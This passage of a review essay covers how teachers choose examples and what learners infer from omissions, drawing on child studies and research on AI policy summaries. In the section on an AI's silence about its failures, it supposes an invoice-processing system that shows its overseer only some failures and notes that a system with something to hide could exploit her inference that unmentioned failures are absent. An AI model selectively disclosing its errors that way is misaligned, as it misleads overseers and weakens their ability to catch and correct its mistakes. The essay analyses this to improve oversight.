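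The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely go further in their theory of natural pedagogy, which holds that infants treat certain signals, such as eye contact and the sound of their own name, as a sign that an adult is about to teach them something general. The best-known evidence is a study of ten-month-olds by Topál and colleagues (2008). An adult repeatedly hides a toy under container A and then, in full view of the child, hides it under container B. Infants typically keep searching under A, but they made this mistake significantly less often when the adult did not call their name or look back and forth between them and the container. On Csibra and Gergely's account, the signals had led infants to learn that toys belong under A, when the adult had only been putting one there.

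This would be a different effect from the one in the rectangle game. Shafto and colleagues attribute it to the prior, because the infant expects a certain kind of lesson before seeing any examples. Their model concerns the likelihood, meaning which examples a teacher would show for each possible lesson. A learner could have one expectation without the other, so the toy experiment gives little direct support to the model of pedagogical sampling.

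Critics also doubt that infants take the signals as a sign of teaching, since eye contact and a familiar name may simply hold their attention. Szufnarowska and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, found that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object after she had looked them in the eye, as natural pedagogy predicts, but also after she had shivered while looking down, which was eye-catching but not addressed to them. Topál's group later repeated the hiding task with dogs, which also made more mistakes when the experimenter used communicative signals. The researchers think the signals work differently in dogs, but the result makes the search error alone weak evidence for a specifically human readiness to be taught.

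The evidence is easier to interpret for older children, who can choose examples themselves. In a study by Rhodes and colleagues (2010), six-year-olds who had to teach someone a fact about dogs preferred to show a golden retriever, a Dalmatian and a collie rather than three Dalmatians. Choosing the varied set is the equivalent of marking opposite corners of a rectangle. Bass et al. (2025) report that children as young as three use the same signals as adults when someone asks them to teach. Preschoolers also explore a toy less after a knowledgeable teacher has demonstrated it, because they draw inferences from what she didn't show.

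### Could teachers be following simpler rules?

Someone who always clicked on corners would match the model's predictions in the rectangle game without thinking about a learner. Most of the experiments above compared the model only with random choice, which is a weak baseline.

Teachers don't always mark the boundary of a category, which is one reason to doubt that they just follow a rule to do so. Avrahami and colleagues (1997) asked people to teach a category of semicircles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Neighbouring examples were hard to tell apart, and teachers preferred clear cases well inside the category. Shafto and colleagues could reproduce this preference by assuming that the learner sees the semicircles imprecisely, so a borderline example might confuse her. They made this adjustment long after the results appeared, so the match is a weaker test of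 their model than a prediction made in advance.

The necklace study in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* compared the model directly with simpler rules. Each of its 151 teachers had to fit three short patterns of green and orange beads into one ten-bead necklace. Suppose the patterns are 000, 11 and 001, where 0 and 1 stand for the two colours. The necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain all three, but a learner could also find 13 wrong sets of three patterns in the first and 46 in the second. A teacher who thinks about the learner should therefore prefer the first.

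The pedagogical model fitted people's necklaces better than random choice or a rule that only favours simple necklaces. The best fit came from combining the model with a rule that lays out the patterns one after another from the left. This combination also fitted better than the left-to-right rule alone. Teachers apparently thought about which interpretations the necklace would still allow, and also expected learners to read it like a line of text. The standard model does not include that expectation about reading order.

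Another 295 people tried to recover the patterns, thinking that a teacher had made every necklace. They did best with necklaces that people had made, next best with the model's and worst with random ones. This is good evidence that human teachers choose helpful examples, but there is little sign of pedagogical reading. Learners found on average only 0.99 of the three patterns, while a simulated literal reader that assumed strong sampling found 1.17. Some learners may not have been paying attention, since in 30% of trials the learner reported patterns that were not in the necklace.

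Ouyang and Frank studied richer concepts by asking 39 people to teach rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits". The teachers tended to give examples in contrasting pairs, with a string that fits the rule followed by one that nearly fits. For instance, a teacher might show that 12345 fits and then that 1234A doesn't. Teachers in the rectangle game didn't pair their points like this, so people may teach complex concepts differently from simple ones.

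The researchers then gave these examples to two computer learners, one that assumed weak sampling and one that assumed a helpful teacher. The second often did much better, in one case raising the probability of the right rule from 25% to 80%, but the two did equally well at α = 1. Ouyang and Frank suggest that human teachers may favour the best examples more strongly than α = 1 implies, although Shafto and colleagues had used that value for all their results.

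### Teaching by doing

People can also teach by carrying out a task while someone watches. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked people to move across a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal. Some colours were safe, and stepping on others lost them points. People took efficient routes when they were only doing the task, but went out of their way to step on safe tiles when they were showing someone else which colours were safe. The teacher in Milli and Dragan's example of the robot and the grass behaves the same way, and engineers have since used Ho's data to study how machines should interpret such behaviour.

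Tominaga, Knoblich and Sebanz (2022) found that expert pianists similarly exaggerated specific features of a piece when they played it for teaching. In both cases, the performance is informative because it departs from what the person would normally do. But an observer who doesn't realize it is a lesson might wrongly conclude that the walker likes green tiles, or that the pianist always plays that way.

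### What teachers get wrong about learners

To choose good examples, a teacher has to know which possibilities the learner is considering. In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues gave adults a simple teaching task. Learners who were new to the task failed to learn, although the teachers were highly confident that they had taught well. The researchers compared the teachers' choices with a formal model of a rational teacher and found that the examples were of high quality but did not rule out other hypotheses that newcomers found plausible. A second experiment supported this explanation.

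In Ouyang and Frank's study, some learners who were meant to discover the string rule "exactly five digits" thought that the digits had to be in increasing order. Someone who already knows the rule sees 12345 as just a convenient five-digit number, and it takes them some effort to notice that it also suggests increasing order.

Young children are even more sure of their teaching. According to *The cultural evolution of teaching*, three-year-olds tend to assume that another child has learned a game because they taught it. One explanation they give is "I know that he learnt it because I taught him!" Four- and five-year-olds pay more attention to how well the other child plays, and can work out what he knows from his mistakes. The adults who taught rectangles, necklaces and string rules could not do this, because they chose all their examples before any learner responded.

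## What do learners conclude from what a teacher leaves out?

When a teacher leaves out something important, a learner who trusts the teacher may conclude that it doesn't exist and stop looking for it. Suppose a woman tells a child that she will show him how her toy works, pulls a tube to make it squeak, and stops there. The child can reason that she knows the toy and wants him to understand it, so she would have shown him if it also lit up. It therefore probably doesn't light up. The overseer who saw a moderate failure and ruled out severe ones reasoned the same way.

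Bayes' rule shows how strong this inference should be. Let p be the learner's prior probability that the toy does something else, and s the probability that the teacher would have shown it if it did. Then, after a lesson that includes only the squeak:

P(something else | only the squeak shown) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

Suppose a child thinks there is a 50% chance that something is true, and the teacher doesn't mention it. If the teacher had a 90% chance of mentioning it if it were true, the child's estimate should fall to 9%. If that chance was 50%, the estimate should fall only to 33%, and if it was zero, the estimate should stay at 50%. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* applies similar reasoning to events in general, and predicts that what people infer from an event's absence depends on how much they expected the event.

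The value of s is high only if the teacher probably knew about the other function, was able to show it and thought it worth showing to this learner. These probabilities multiply, so if each is 90%, s is only 73%, and the child should still think there is a 21% chance that the toy does something else.

### A toy that does more than squeak

Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, derived the same inference from the model of pedagogical sampling. A helpful teacher should show every function, because leaving one out leaves the learner with more possibilities to consider. She can skip the parts that do nothing, since learners already expect most parts to do nothing. Under weak sampling, where someone presses parts at random without knowing what they do, a squeak from one part is no evidence about the untried parts.

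To test this, the researchers built a toy from coloured pipes with four hidden functions: one tube squeaked, another lit up, a pad played music and a pair of tubes contained a mirror. At a science museum, 85 preschoolers aged four to six played with the toy in one of four groups. In the teaching group, an adult said "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and made it squeak twice. The interrupted group saw the same demonstration, but the adult then said she had to stop and take care of something. In the accident group, she claimed to have just found the toy and pretended to set off the squeak by accident. The baseline group saw no demonstration. Before leaving the children to play, she told all of them to try to figure out how the toy worked.

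| Group | Children | Playing time | Kinds of action tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 25 | 119 s | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted | 20 | 180 s | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accident | 20 | 133 s | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| Baseline | 20 | 206 s | 6.2 | – | 1.15 |

The teaching group differed significantly from the average of the other groups on every measure. Its children also tried fewer kinds of action in the first minute, so they weren't finding less just because they stopped sooner. These tests don't show that the teaching group differed from each of the other groups, and its playing time was close to the accident group's. The interrupted group is the most informative comparison, because those children had the same lesson and differed only in having a reason to think it was unfinished.

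A second experiment, with 64 children, varied whom the adult was teaching. A teacher chooses what to show based on what her pupil already knows, so a child who overhears a lesson should draw conclusions from what it leaves out only if the pupil knows about as much as he does. Children who were taught directly found an average of 0.50 other functions of the toy. Those who overheard the adult teaching another child found 0.75, those who overheard her teaching their own parent found 1.31, and those who heard her say to herself that she liked to make her toy squeak found 1.00. Bonawitz and colleagues can't entirely rule out that children paid less attention when the pupil was their parent, but children learned about the squeaker equally well in both overheard lessons.

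The children responded to all three conditions for learning from an omission. They explored more when the adult seemed not to know the toy, when she couldn't finish, and when she had chosen the lesson for someone unlike them.

The researchers built a toy with more functions than they demonstrated, so their experiments mostly show the downside of this inference. If the toy had only squeaked, the inference would have saved the taught children a pointless search. A demonstration can also help children find a function they would otherwise miss. In a later experiment with toddlers, only two of the 18 who saw no demonstration found the function that the adult had shown to the others.

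### Does the effect hold up elsewhere?

In *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues (2016) tested 77 American two-year-olds with a felt pyramid that beeped, buzzed and hid a mirror and an embroidered duck. Toddlers who had a full lesson about the beeper spent 66% of their playing time on it, compared with 48% after an interrupted lesson and 47% after an apparent accident, and tried fewer kinds of action than the other groups.

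Adults often teach American children, who may simply have learned to copy what adults show them. The researchers therefore repeated the test in five Yucatec Mayan villages in Mexico, where young children learn mostly by watching and adults seldom teach them explicitly. The experimenter either taught the child about the beeper or pressed it absent-mindedly while talking on the phone. The 17 Mayan children who were taught tried 4.2 kinds of action on average, and the 19 who saw the phone call tried 5.4. Among 30 American children, the averages were 2.9 and 5.5. The difference between the cultures was not statistically significant, although a study with groups this small could easily miss a real difference.

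Experience may still matter. Among the Mayan children who had the lesson, the older half spent 85% of their time on the beeper and the younger half 49%, while age made no difference among the Americans. *Child-directed teaching and social learning at 18 months of age* (Shneidman, Gaskins and Woodward, 2016) also found that direct teaching did not affect how much Mayan infants imitated an adult. American infants imitated more overall if they were taught in their first session than if they only watched.

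The most recent test, *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025), partially replicated the original study with 148 Hungarian preschoolers. Children tried an average of 4.4 kinds of action after a full demonstration and 6.2 after an interrupted one. After the full demonstration they discovered an average of 0.72 other functions, as in the original study. This was significantly fewer than in the baseline group, but the planned comparison with the other experimental groups narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold. Playing time was about the same in all the experimental groups.

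The Hungarian study also included children who found a function by themselves. As soon as they did, the adult took the toy away and told them that this was how to play with it. These children went on to try 5.8 kinds of action, not significantly fewer than the baseline group. Zsoldos and Király conclude that teaching and exploration can complement each other. The result also fits the reasoning about omission. The child had found the function by chance and the adult hadn't chosen it from everything the toy could do, so the child had little reason to think it was the only one. But the evidence for this difference is not strong. The researchers replaced ten children who would not or could not find a function, so those who remained may have been keener explorers. When the researchers pooled the groups, children tried fewer kinds of action after teaching, whether or not they had found the function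 themselves.

Teachers may be able to make a demonstration limit learners' discoveries less by changing what they say. Kittredge, Klahr and Fisher tested this in a study presented at an American Educational Research Association symposium, *Sensitivity to Subtleties in Children's Early Learning and Teaching* (2015). Children aged four to seven searched a miniature forest for toy animals. Those who first saw an adult find a lizard discovered fewer animals in other kinds of hiding place than children who saw no demonstration. If the adult added that there could be lots of other ways to find animals, children discovered about as many as those who saw no demonstration. However, they did at best marginally better than children who saw the demonstration without this hint, so it is not clear how much the hint helps.

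Asking a question may work better than direct instruction, because a question can point to something important without implying that there is nothing else to find. Yu, Landrum and colleagues tested 180 children aged four to six and found that direct instruction taught them effectively but reduced their exploration. A question from a knowledgeable teacher also taught them effectively, and it encouraged them to explore.

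Kittredge and colleagues also mention a museum study (Van Schijndel et al., 2010) in which a demonstration reduced exploration at one exhibit but increased it at another that children rarely explored by themselves. A lesson can give learners ideas to try as well as reasons to stop exploring, and which effect is stronger probably depends on how much they would have explored without it.

### When the learner knows that something is missing

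A child who explores a toy less may think that it does nothing else, that squeaking it is the most fun way to play, or that he isn't allowed to play any other way. Shneidman and colleagues say that they can't tell from their results with toddlers which explanation is right. Better evidence comes from asking children to judge a teacher when they already know what he left out.

*Order Matters* (Gweon and Asaba, 2018) describes an experiment of this kind that Gweon, Pelton and colleagues published in 2014. Six- and seven-year-olds watched a puppet teach another puppet one function of a toy. For some children the toy had only that function, and for others it had three more. The teacher did the same thing in both cases, but children rated him significantly lower when he had left functions out. They therefore expected a demonstration to cover what the toy could do. The same teacher then showed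 them one function of a new toy, and they explored it more broadly if he had left something out before. In terms of the formula, they had lowered their estimate of s for this teacher.

Gweon and Asaba repeated the rating task with 28 children of the same age. On a scale from 0 to 20, the children gave the complete teacher an average of 15.3 and the incomplete teacher 8.3. Most of the children who explained their ratings mentioned that the incomplete teacher hadn't taught everything, although nothing he taught was false.

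Four- and five-year-olds were less reliable. Those who saw the complete teacher first rated the incomplete one about six points lower. Those who saw the incomplete teacher first rated both about equally. The researchers excluded 34 children in this age group who failed a simple check on whether they could use the scale, but including them didn't change the pattern. In a further test, 32 four-year-olds watched both teachers before choosing the better one, and 72% chose the complete teacher.

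The younger children seem to have had trouble imagining, without an example, what else the teacher could have shown. Drawing a conclusion from an omission is apparently easier than recognizing that the omission is misleading. Even two-year-olds explore less after a lesson, but children may not reliably rate a teacher lower for an incomplete lesson until they are six.

### Didn't know or didn't show?

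A teacher can also leave things out because he doesn't know about them. Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon (2017), in *Didn't know, or didn't show?*, asked 24 preschoolers to rate teachers who demonstrated a toy with four functions. A teacher who knew all four but showed one averaged 7.8 out of 20. A teacher who showed the same function but had discovered only that one before the learner walked in averaged 11.5. A teacher who knew all four and showed two of the dull ones averaged 11.9. Showing the two interesting functions instead made no difference to the rating.

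Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues (2015), in *Not by number alone*, had earlier modelled how adults make such judgements. In the models so far, the learner assumes a value of α, which controls how strongly the teacher favours helpful examples. Here she has to infer it from what he shows:

P(α | d, f) ∝ P_teacher(d | f, α) × P(α)

where P_teacher(d | f, α) ∝ exp(α × U(d) − C(d))

Here f is the set of functions the teacher knows and d is what he demonstrates. U(d) is how much the demonstration helps the learner, giving more weight to valuable functions, and C(d) is the effort it takes. A teacher with α = 0 cares only about saving effort, while one with a high α will make the effort to show more. If he knows four functions and shows one, his α is probably low. If he knows only one and shows it, leaving out the others isn't evidence of a low α, because he couldn't have shown them.

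The researchers showed 1,024 adults cartoons covering fifteen combinations of what a teacher knew and what he taught. The model accounted for 96% of the variation in the average ratings, although the researchers had fitted two of its parameters to those averages. Adults gave higher ratings to teachers who showed more functions or more valuable ones, and lower ratings to those who knew more than they taught. But they did not completely excuse ignorance. Among teachers who taught everything they knew, those who knew two functions scored higher than those who knew one.

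A learner can judge a teacher fairly and still misjudge how much he has left out. An honest teacher who knows only one of four functions deserves no blame for showing just that one, but a learner who assumes he has shown everything will miss the other three. She should keep exploring even if she thinks well of him.

Leaving things out can also be good teaching. Bass and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a toy that had 20 buttons, only three of which worked. When the learner already expected most buttons to do nothing, children preferred a teacher who pressed only the three working buttons over one who pressed all 20. The first teacher could safely skip the other 17 because the learner would correctly guess that they did nothing.

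In all these studies, the children and adults who judged the teachers already knew what the toy could do. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026) point out in *The Quantity-Competence Presumption* that learners usually don't have such knowledge. They tested how children choose between speakers when they can't check what is true. One puppet said things like "a dibleur is a dibleur", which is certainly true but useless. The other said that a dibleur is a bird, which might be false. Among 225 children aged four to eleven, even the youngest preferred to learn from the second puppet. They switched to the first only when the second made claims that were obviously wrong.

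Children in a second study (n = 159) judged that speakers who gave more information knew more. This is a sensible guess about a stranger, since people usually can't share knowledge they don't have. But each added detail could be wrong, and a speaker can give many details about one part of a subject while knowing nothing about the rest. A learner who treats the amount of detail as a sign of knowledge may then infer too much from what the speaker leaves out.

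### What an AI's silence about its failures is worth

In philosophy, *The epistemology of absence-based inference* builds on Sanford Goldberg's idea of epistemic coverage to study when people can rely on a source's silence. Roughly, a source covers a subject well for someone if, for most claims she might wonder about, relying on it gives her evidence for the claim exactly when the claim is true. A person who follows the news can conclude that no major earthquake hit her country yesterday, because she would have heard, but not that nobody on her street lost a cat, because the news rarely reports lost cats.

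Suppose an AI system processes a company's invoices, and its overseer asks what mistakes it makes. It shows her several invoices on which it misread handwritten amounts. Because she trusts it, she concludes that it handles printed invoices well and checks only the handwritten ones. If she is right, she will catch most of the errors in much less time. But if the system also confuses currencies on printed invoices, she will miss those errors, and she won't see the evidence that her conclusion was wrong because she no longer checks printed invoices.

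Suppose she initially thought there was a 50% chance of a second common kind of failure, and a 90% chance that the system would have shown it to her if it existed. Her estimate then falls to 9%. But the 90% is right only if the system knows about its failures. If it knows about only half of them, and would show her 90% of those, then s, the chance that it would have shown her the failure, is 45%, and her estimate should be 35%. She can make this mistake even though every example it showed her was genuine and it may not have been hiding anything, but a system with something to hide could exploit the same inference.

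The other two conditions can also fail. The system may know about the currency errors but be unable to show them because the invoices are confidential. Or it may have prepared its examples for engineers, who already know about the currency problem. The overseer would then be like the child who overhears a lesson meant for his parent, except that she may not know who the examples were meant for.

The system could tell the overseer which kinds of invoice it had checked for errors and warn her that there may be other failures, though the forest experiment is only modest evidence that a general warning would change what she does. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest letting children explore before the lesson. Similarly, the overseer could review a random batch of invoices before asking the system about its failures, when she has no reason yet to look only at the handwritten ones.

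## Can an AI teach people its goals by showing chosen behaviour?

Well-chosen examples of an agent's behaviour can help people predict what it will do next. The gains so far are modest, and most of the evidence comes from simulations with simple goals, such as a car's trade-off between safety and efficiency. Choosing good examples is hard because people draw different conclusions from the same behaviour, so an example that helps one viewer may barely help another.

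### Inferring a goal and teaching one

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible, where a reward function sets how much each outcome is worth. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards, looking for reward functions that would make the agent's behaviour the best choice. To keep the search manageable, researchers usually write the reward as a weighted sum:

R = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + …

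Each feature f measures something that happens, such as how many moves a robot makes, and each weight w is how much the agent gains or loses from it. Doubling every weight would not change the agent's behaviour, so people can learn from that behaviour only how the weights compare with one another.

Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, give the example of a delivery robot on a grid. The robot loses 1 point for each move and 3 for crossing a patch of mud, but a person watching doesn't know the penalty for mud. She first sees the robot make two extra moves to get around a patch, so the penalty must be at least 2 points. Then she sees it go straight through where a detour would have taken four extra moves, so the penalty is at most 4. She still doesn't know the exact figure, but a detour on a grid always adds an even number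 of moves, so she can predict what the robot will do at any single patch of mud.

She learned a lot from those two maps because each was close to the point where the robot's choice would change. In the reversed problem, a program that has the robot's weights searches for maps like these.

### Teaching people how a car drives

Huang and colleagues simulated a self-driving car whose reward function penalized getting close to another car, accelerating, departing from its starting speed, turning and falling short of its destination. Their program could choose from 21,216 motorway situations, each with three lanes and one other car. In the informative ones, the car could use either of two strategies. Depending on the situation, it could merge in front of the other car or behind it, follow a car ahead or overtake it, or escape a tailgater by speeding up or changing lanes.

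The program first picks the situation that would most increase a simulated viewer's belief in the true weights. It then keeps adding the situation that helps most given those already picked, until it has ten or nothing more helps. Computer scientists call this greedy selection, because the program never reconsiders an earlier pick. It can miss the best possible set, but the result is provably close to the best if the viewer starts by considering all the possible weights equally likely and only rules some out as she watches.

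What the program picks depends on how it simulates the viewer. An exact viewer rules out every set of weights for which the car's path was not precisely the best one. A single example was enough to teach her, because in that situation every other set of weights would have produced an at least slightly different path. A real passenger would not notice a difference of a few centimetres. Huang and colleagues therefore also simulated approximate viewers, such as one who updates her beliefs like this:

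P(weights | path) ∝ P(weights) × exp(−λ × distance)

The distance is between the path the viewer saw and the path the car would have taken with those weights, and λ (lambda) sets how sharply she distinguishes between paths. Other approximate viewers rule out a set of weights completely, but only if the distance is above a threshold. The researchers measured distance by the reward the car would have given up, by the physical gap between the paths, or by whether the paths followed the same strategy. This gave them five approximate viewers.

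The researchers then taught real people with the examples the program had chosen for each simulated viewer. In each of six tests afterwards, participants picked which of four paths the car would take and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their score on each test was that rating, made negative if they were wrong. Of 191 participants, 161 passed an attention check.

People scored highest after seeing examples chosen for a viewer who rules out weights only when the car's path would have looked clearly different. They did significantly better than people who saw the single example chosen for the exact viewer (p = 0.025). This comparison is somewhat generous, because the researchers picked the best of the five approximate viewers using the same data. Examples chosen for most of the other approximate viewers did not work much better than the exact viewer's single example, although there were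 more of them. The number of examples had almost no correlation with people's scores (r = 0.03).

A passenger could also watch the car drive and learn from whatever happens. Another group saw eight random situations, which imitated this kind of learning, and 28 of its members passed the attention check. The best chosen examples led to higher scores than the random ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The single example chosen for the exact viewer seemed to work worse than the random ones.

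### Why it helped to show every strategy

The researchers then noticed that people did well when a test involved a strategy they had already seen. People who had seen only the opposite strategy did worse than people who had seen neither. For example, someone who had watched the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it would always merge in front. A measure that counted examples of the right strategy as helpful and examples of only the opposite one as harmful correlated strongly with people's scores (r = 0.83).

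They therefore made the program add the most informative example of each strategy it hadn't yet shown, once no further example would noticeably increase the simulated viewer's belief in the true weights. People who saw these examples did significantly better than the random group (p = 0.049). People who saw one random example of each strategy did not (p = 0.159), which suggests that modelling the viewer also helped. But the first result only just reaches the usual threshold for significance, and the researchers did not correct it for multiple comparisons. The tests also included one question on each of the six main strategies, which favours a lesson that covers them all.

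A small calculation shows why one-sided examples might mislead people. Suppose a viewer thinks that, when the gap is wide, the car is equally likely to be one that always merges in front or one that does so half the time. She then sees it merge in front once when the gap is wide. How confident should she be that it always does this?

| How she interprets the example | Belief that the car always merges in front |
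|---|---|
| She notices the gap and sees that either kind of car would merge in front here | 50% |
| She overlooks the gap and assumes this is a random merge | 67% |
| She overlooks the gap and assumes a helpful teacher chose this merge (one round of reasoning, α = 1) | 80% |

In the last row, the viewer reasons that a teacher would probably have shown the car merging behind if it ever did. If she then sees it merge behind, she reaches the right answer under all three interpretations. So coverage can help even when the program doesn't know how the viewer reasons.

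Huang and colleagues suggest other explanations. People may copy what they saw without inferring a goal, or consider features that the model leaves out. They may guess the car's strategy before the details of its path. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, or rule out that people were learning from what the lesson omitted, as the children with the squeaking toy did.

### Some viewers copy instead of inferring goals

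In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when viewers predict an agent's behaviour by copying the examples they have seen. A policy is an agent's rule for what to do in each situation, and a policy summary is a small set of examples meant to give people an overview of it. The researchers built one kind of summary for viewers who infer the agent's goal and then work out how it would pursue that goal, and another for viewers who look for the most similar example and expect the agent to do the same again. Computer scientists call the second method imitation learning.

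Simulated viewers did much better when the summary suited them. On the questions that the researchers later gave to people, these viewers were right 67% to 100% of the time with the matching summary and 11% to 33% of the time with the other.

The human study had 147 participants and two tasks. In one, an agent used six blood measurements to decide whether to give simulated HIV patients each of two drugs. In the other, called a gridworld, an agent moved across a grid of coloured tiles, and each colour was worth a different number of points. Each participant saw one kind of summary for one of the tasks and then predicted nine of the agent's actions.

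| Task | Correct with the summary for copying | Correct with the summary for inferring goals | Correct by random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Gridworld | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants said they had copied from similar cases, and only one described anything like inferring a goal. The summary designed for copying suited this approach and worked significantly better than the other summary. It may also have helped that it showed 12 separate cases, while the other showed four sequences of three consecutive cases.

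In the gridworld, the two summaries worked about equally well. When participants described how they made their predictions, 27% said they inferred a goal and 15% said they copied, while the other answers were too vague to classify. Those who described inferring a goal got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for those who described copying. This doesn't prove that inferring goals caused the better predictions, because people who understood the agent for some other reason would also find it easier to describe its goal. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only the colours mattered.

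How informative an example is therefore depends on how the viewer learns. The two mud maps are excellent for someone working out the robot's penalty for driving through mud, but someone who copies what she sees would learn more from a range of ordinary maps like those she will meet later. If she saw only examples of the robot driving through mud, she might expect it to do so on every map.

The right choice also depends on the task. Lage and colleagues suggest that people copy more when a subject is unfamiliar. Predicting a doctor's choice from her goal requires knowing what the drugs do, whereas almost anyone can plan a route across a grid. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, found much less copying in two grid tasks. Of 25 people who had to explain their reasoning, 15 mostly described the robot's rewards and penalties, and only two mostly copied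 earlier examples. These 15 also predicted the robot's behaviour better than most of the others, although two copiers are too few for a firm comparison.

Narayan mainly wanted to know whether people learn more by correcting wrong paths, a method that often works in mathematics lessons. The study found no significant benefit, but only 39 people took part and 30 returned for the later test.

### Adapting the lesson to the viewer

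If viewers differ, a program can test them as it teaches and adjust the lesson. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by the three researchers who devised the mud example, used a fixed sequence of demonstrations. Its program chose them by comparing what the robot would do with what the viewer probably expected. People improved on the ideas taught late in the lesson but did worse on the early ones, perhaps because the lesson moved too fast.

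Lee and colleagues' newer program uses a particle filter, which keeps a large set of guesses about what the viewer believes the weights are. After each demonstration or test answer, the program raises the probability of the guesses that fit. If the viewer gets a test wrong, the program shows her the correct path and another demonstration aimed at her mistake, then tests her again.

The researchers compared a full version, which included tests, corrections and extra demonstrations, with an intermediate version without the extra demonstrations and with a fixed sequence. They analysed data from 204 people, who learned about a delivery robot and a robot that could ride a skateboard. They measured regret, which is the reward lost by following the path a person predicted instead of the robot's best path. Average regret was 0.42 after the fixed sequence, 0.29 after the intermediate version and 0.24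 after the full version.

The full version reduced regret by 43%, mostly in the harder skateboard task. The intermediate version did not differ significantly from either of the others, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra demonstrations and how much from the tests and corrections. The three groups rated their understanding about equally, so people may not be good judges of whether such a lesson has worked.

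Viewers can also help choose the examples. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, combined examples chosen by a program with a tool that let people ask what the agent would do in any situation. People learned more from the combination than from the program's examples alone. The tool could fill gaps the program left, but only if the viewer knew what to ask.

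### Policy summaries in 2025 and 2026

Many policy summaries don't model the viewer, so everyone gets the same summary, whatever they already know. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that select important or critical states, meaning situations with a large effect on the agent's behaviour. One common measure of importance is the difference between the reward an agent can expect from its best action and from its worst. For a self-driving car, this might select a near-collision over an hour on an empty road.

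Bayesian methods instead start from what the viewer believes. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein propose one in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop collection edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. For each action that their program could show, it calculates

score = P(action | true goal) / average P(action | goal)

where the average is over the goals that the viewer considers possible, weighted by how likely she finds them. Suppose she gives the true goal a probability of 20%. With that goal, the agent would take a detour 90% of the time, but the average over all the goals she is considering is only 30%. The score is 3, and by Bayes' rule, seeing the detour would triple her belief in the true goal to 60%. If she had fully expected the detour, the score would be 1 and she would learn nothing from it. The program also plans ahead, since the agent must act its way from one informative situation to the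 next.

In a gridworld with three possible destinations, a simulated viewer inferred the true rewards more accurately from chosen behaviour than from ordinary behaviour. The researchers had not yet tested the method on people.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) examines what happens when an agent changes. Participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls and had to avoid lava. After each round of corrections, the program offered a new agent, which could be better or worse than the old one, though people tend to assume that their feedback helped. Some participants saw the two agents side by side in the situation where the agents' scores differed most, while others saw them in a random situation or in the one where they had just made corrections. A control group saw no comparison.

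People were significantly better at telling whether an update had helped or harmed an agent when they saw the situations where the old and new versions differed most. Showing these situations is a good way to reveal that an agent has changed for the worse. But viewers who don't know how the situations were chosen may think the difference is typical and overestimate how much the agent has changed.

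Teams of agents add another difficulty, because accurate summaries of each agent can mislead when read together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) points out that each agent's most likely sequence of tasks may not be part of the team's most likely behaviour. For example, two warehouse robots might each use aisle 1 most often, but never at the same time. Separate summaries would suggest that they often meet there.

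A summary can also describe behaviour in words. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, had the language model GPT-4 Turbo describe patterns in an agent's behaviour from written records. Of 192 participants, 75.5% thought this text explained the agent better than a video of its important moments. But participants given the text were not significantly better at picking out the agent that matched their summary than those given the video. That people prefer a summary is therefore weak evidence that it will help them recognize or predict what an agent does.

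### Leaving out the choice of situation

These programs choose what to show for a reason, but most of them assume that the viewer doesn't take this into account. If she did, she would calculate

P(goal | situation, behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal, situation) × P_teacher(situation | goal) × P(goal)

The middle term on the right is the probability that a teacher would pick this situation if the agent had this goal. Huang, Lee, Choudhury and their colleagues leave it out, so their simulated viewers interpret the behaviour literally, without considering why a teacher would choose to show that situation.

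The missing term could change what a viewer concludes. Suppose the viewer has only seen the delivery robot make two extra moves to avoid mud. A literal reader concludes that the penalty for mud is at least 2 points and might be 20. A pedagogical reader can also infer that the penalty is probably not far above 2, because a helpful teacher would probably have shown the robot making a much longer detour if it were 20. That inference is correct for this robot.

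Qian and Unhelkar come close to modelling a pedagogical reader, one who takes into account that the teacher chose the examples. They define the likelihood as how strongly the user would expect the teacher to show this example if a given hypothesis about the agent were true. But their program instead uses the probability that the agent would take the action shown in that situation, which again leaves out the teacher's choice.

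Machines can learn from a teacher's choice of demonstrations. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Brown and Niekum built a learning program that takes into account that its demonstrations were chosen rather than randomly sampled. It learned more efficiently from informative demonstrations than a standard program did.

It is much less clear whether people do the same when they watch a robot. The experiments by Huang, Lage, Lee and their colleagues varied which examples people saw, but not what people believed about how the examples were chosen. In the widget experiment, changing that belief changed how widely people generalized from the same kind of cards. Beliefs about how a robot's demonstrations were chosen could have a similar effect. If so, a program that simulates only literal readers would misjudge what some viewers learn.

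## Can chosen examples show people where an AI errs?

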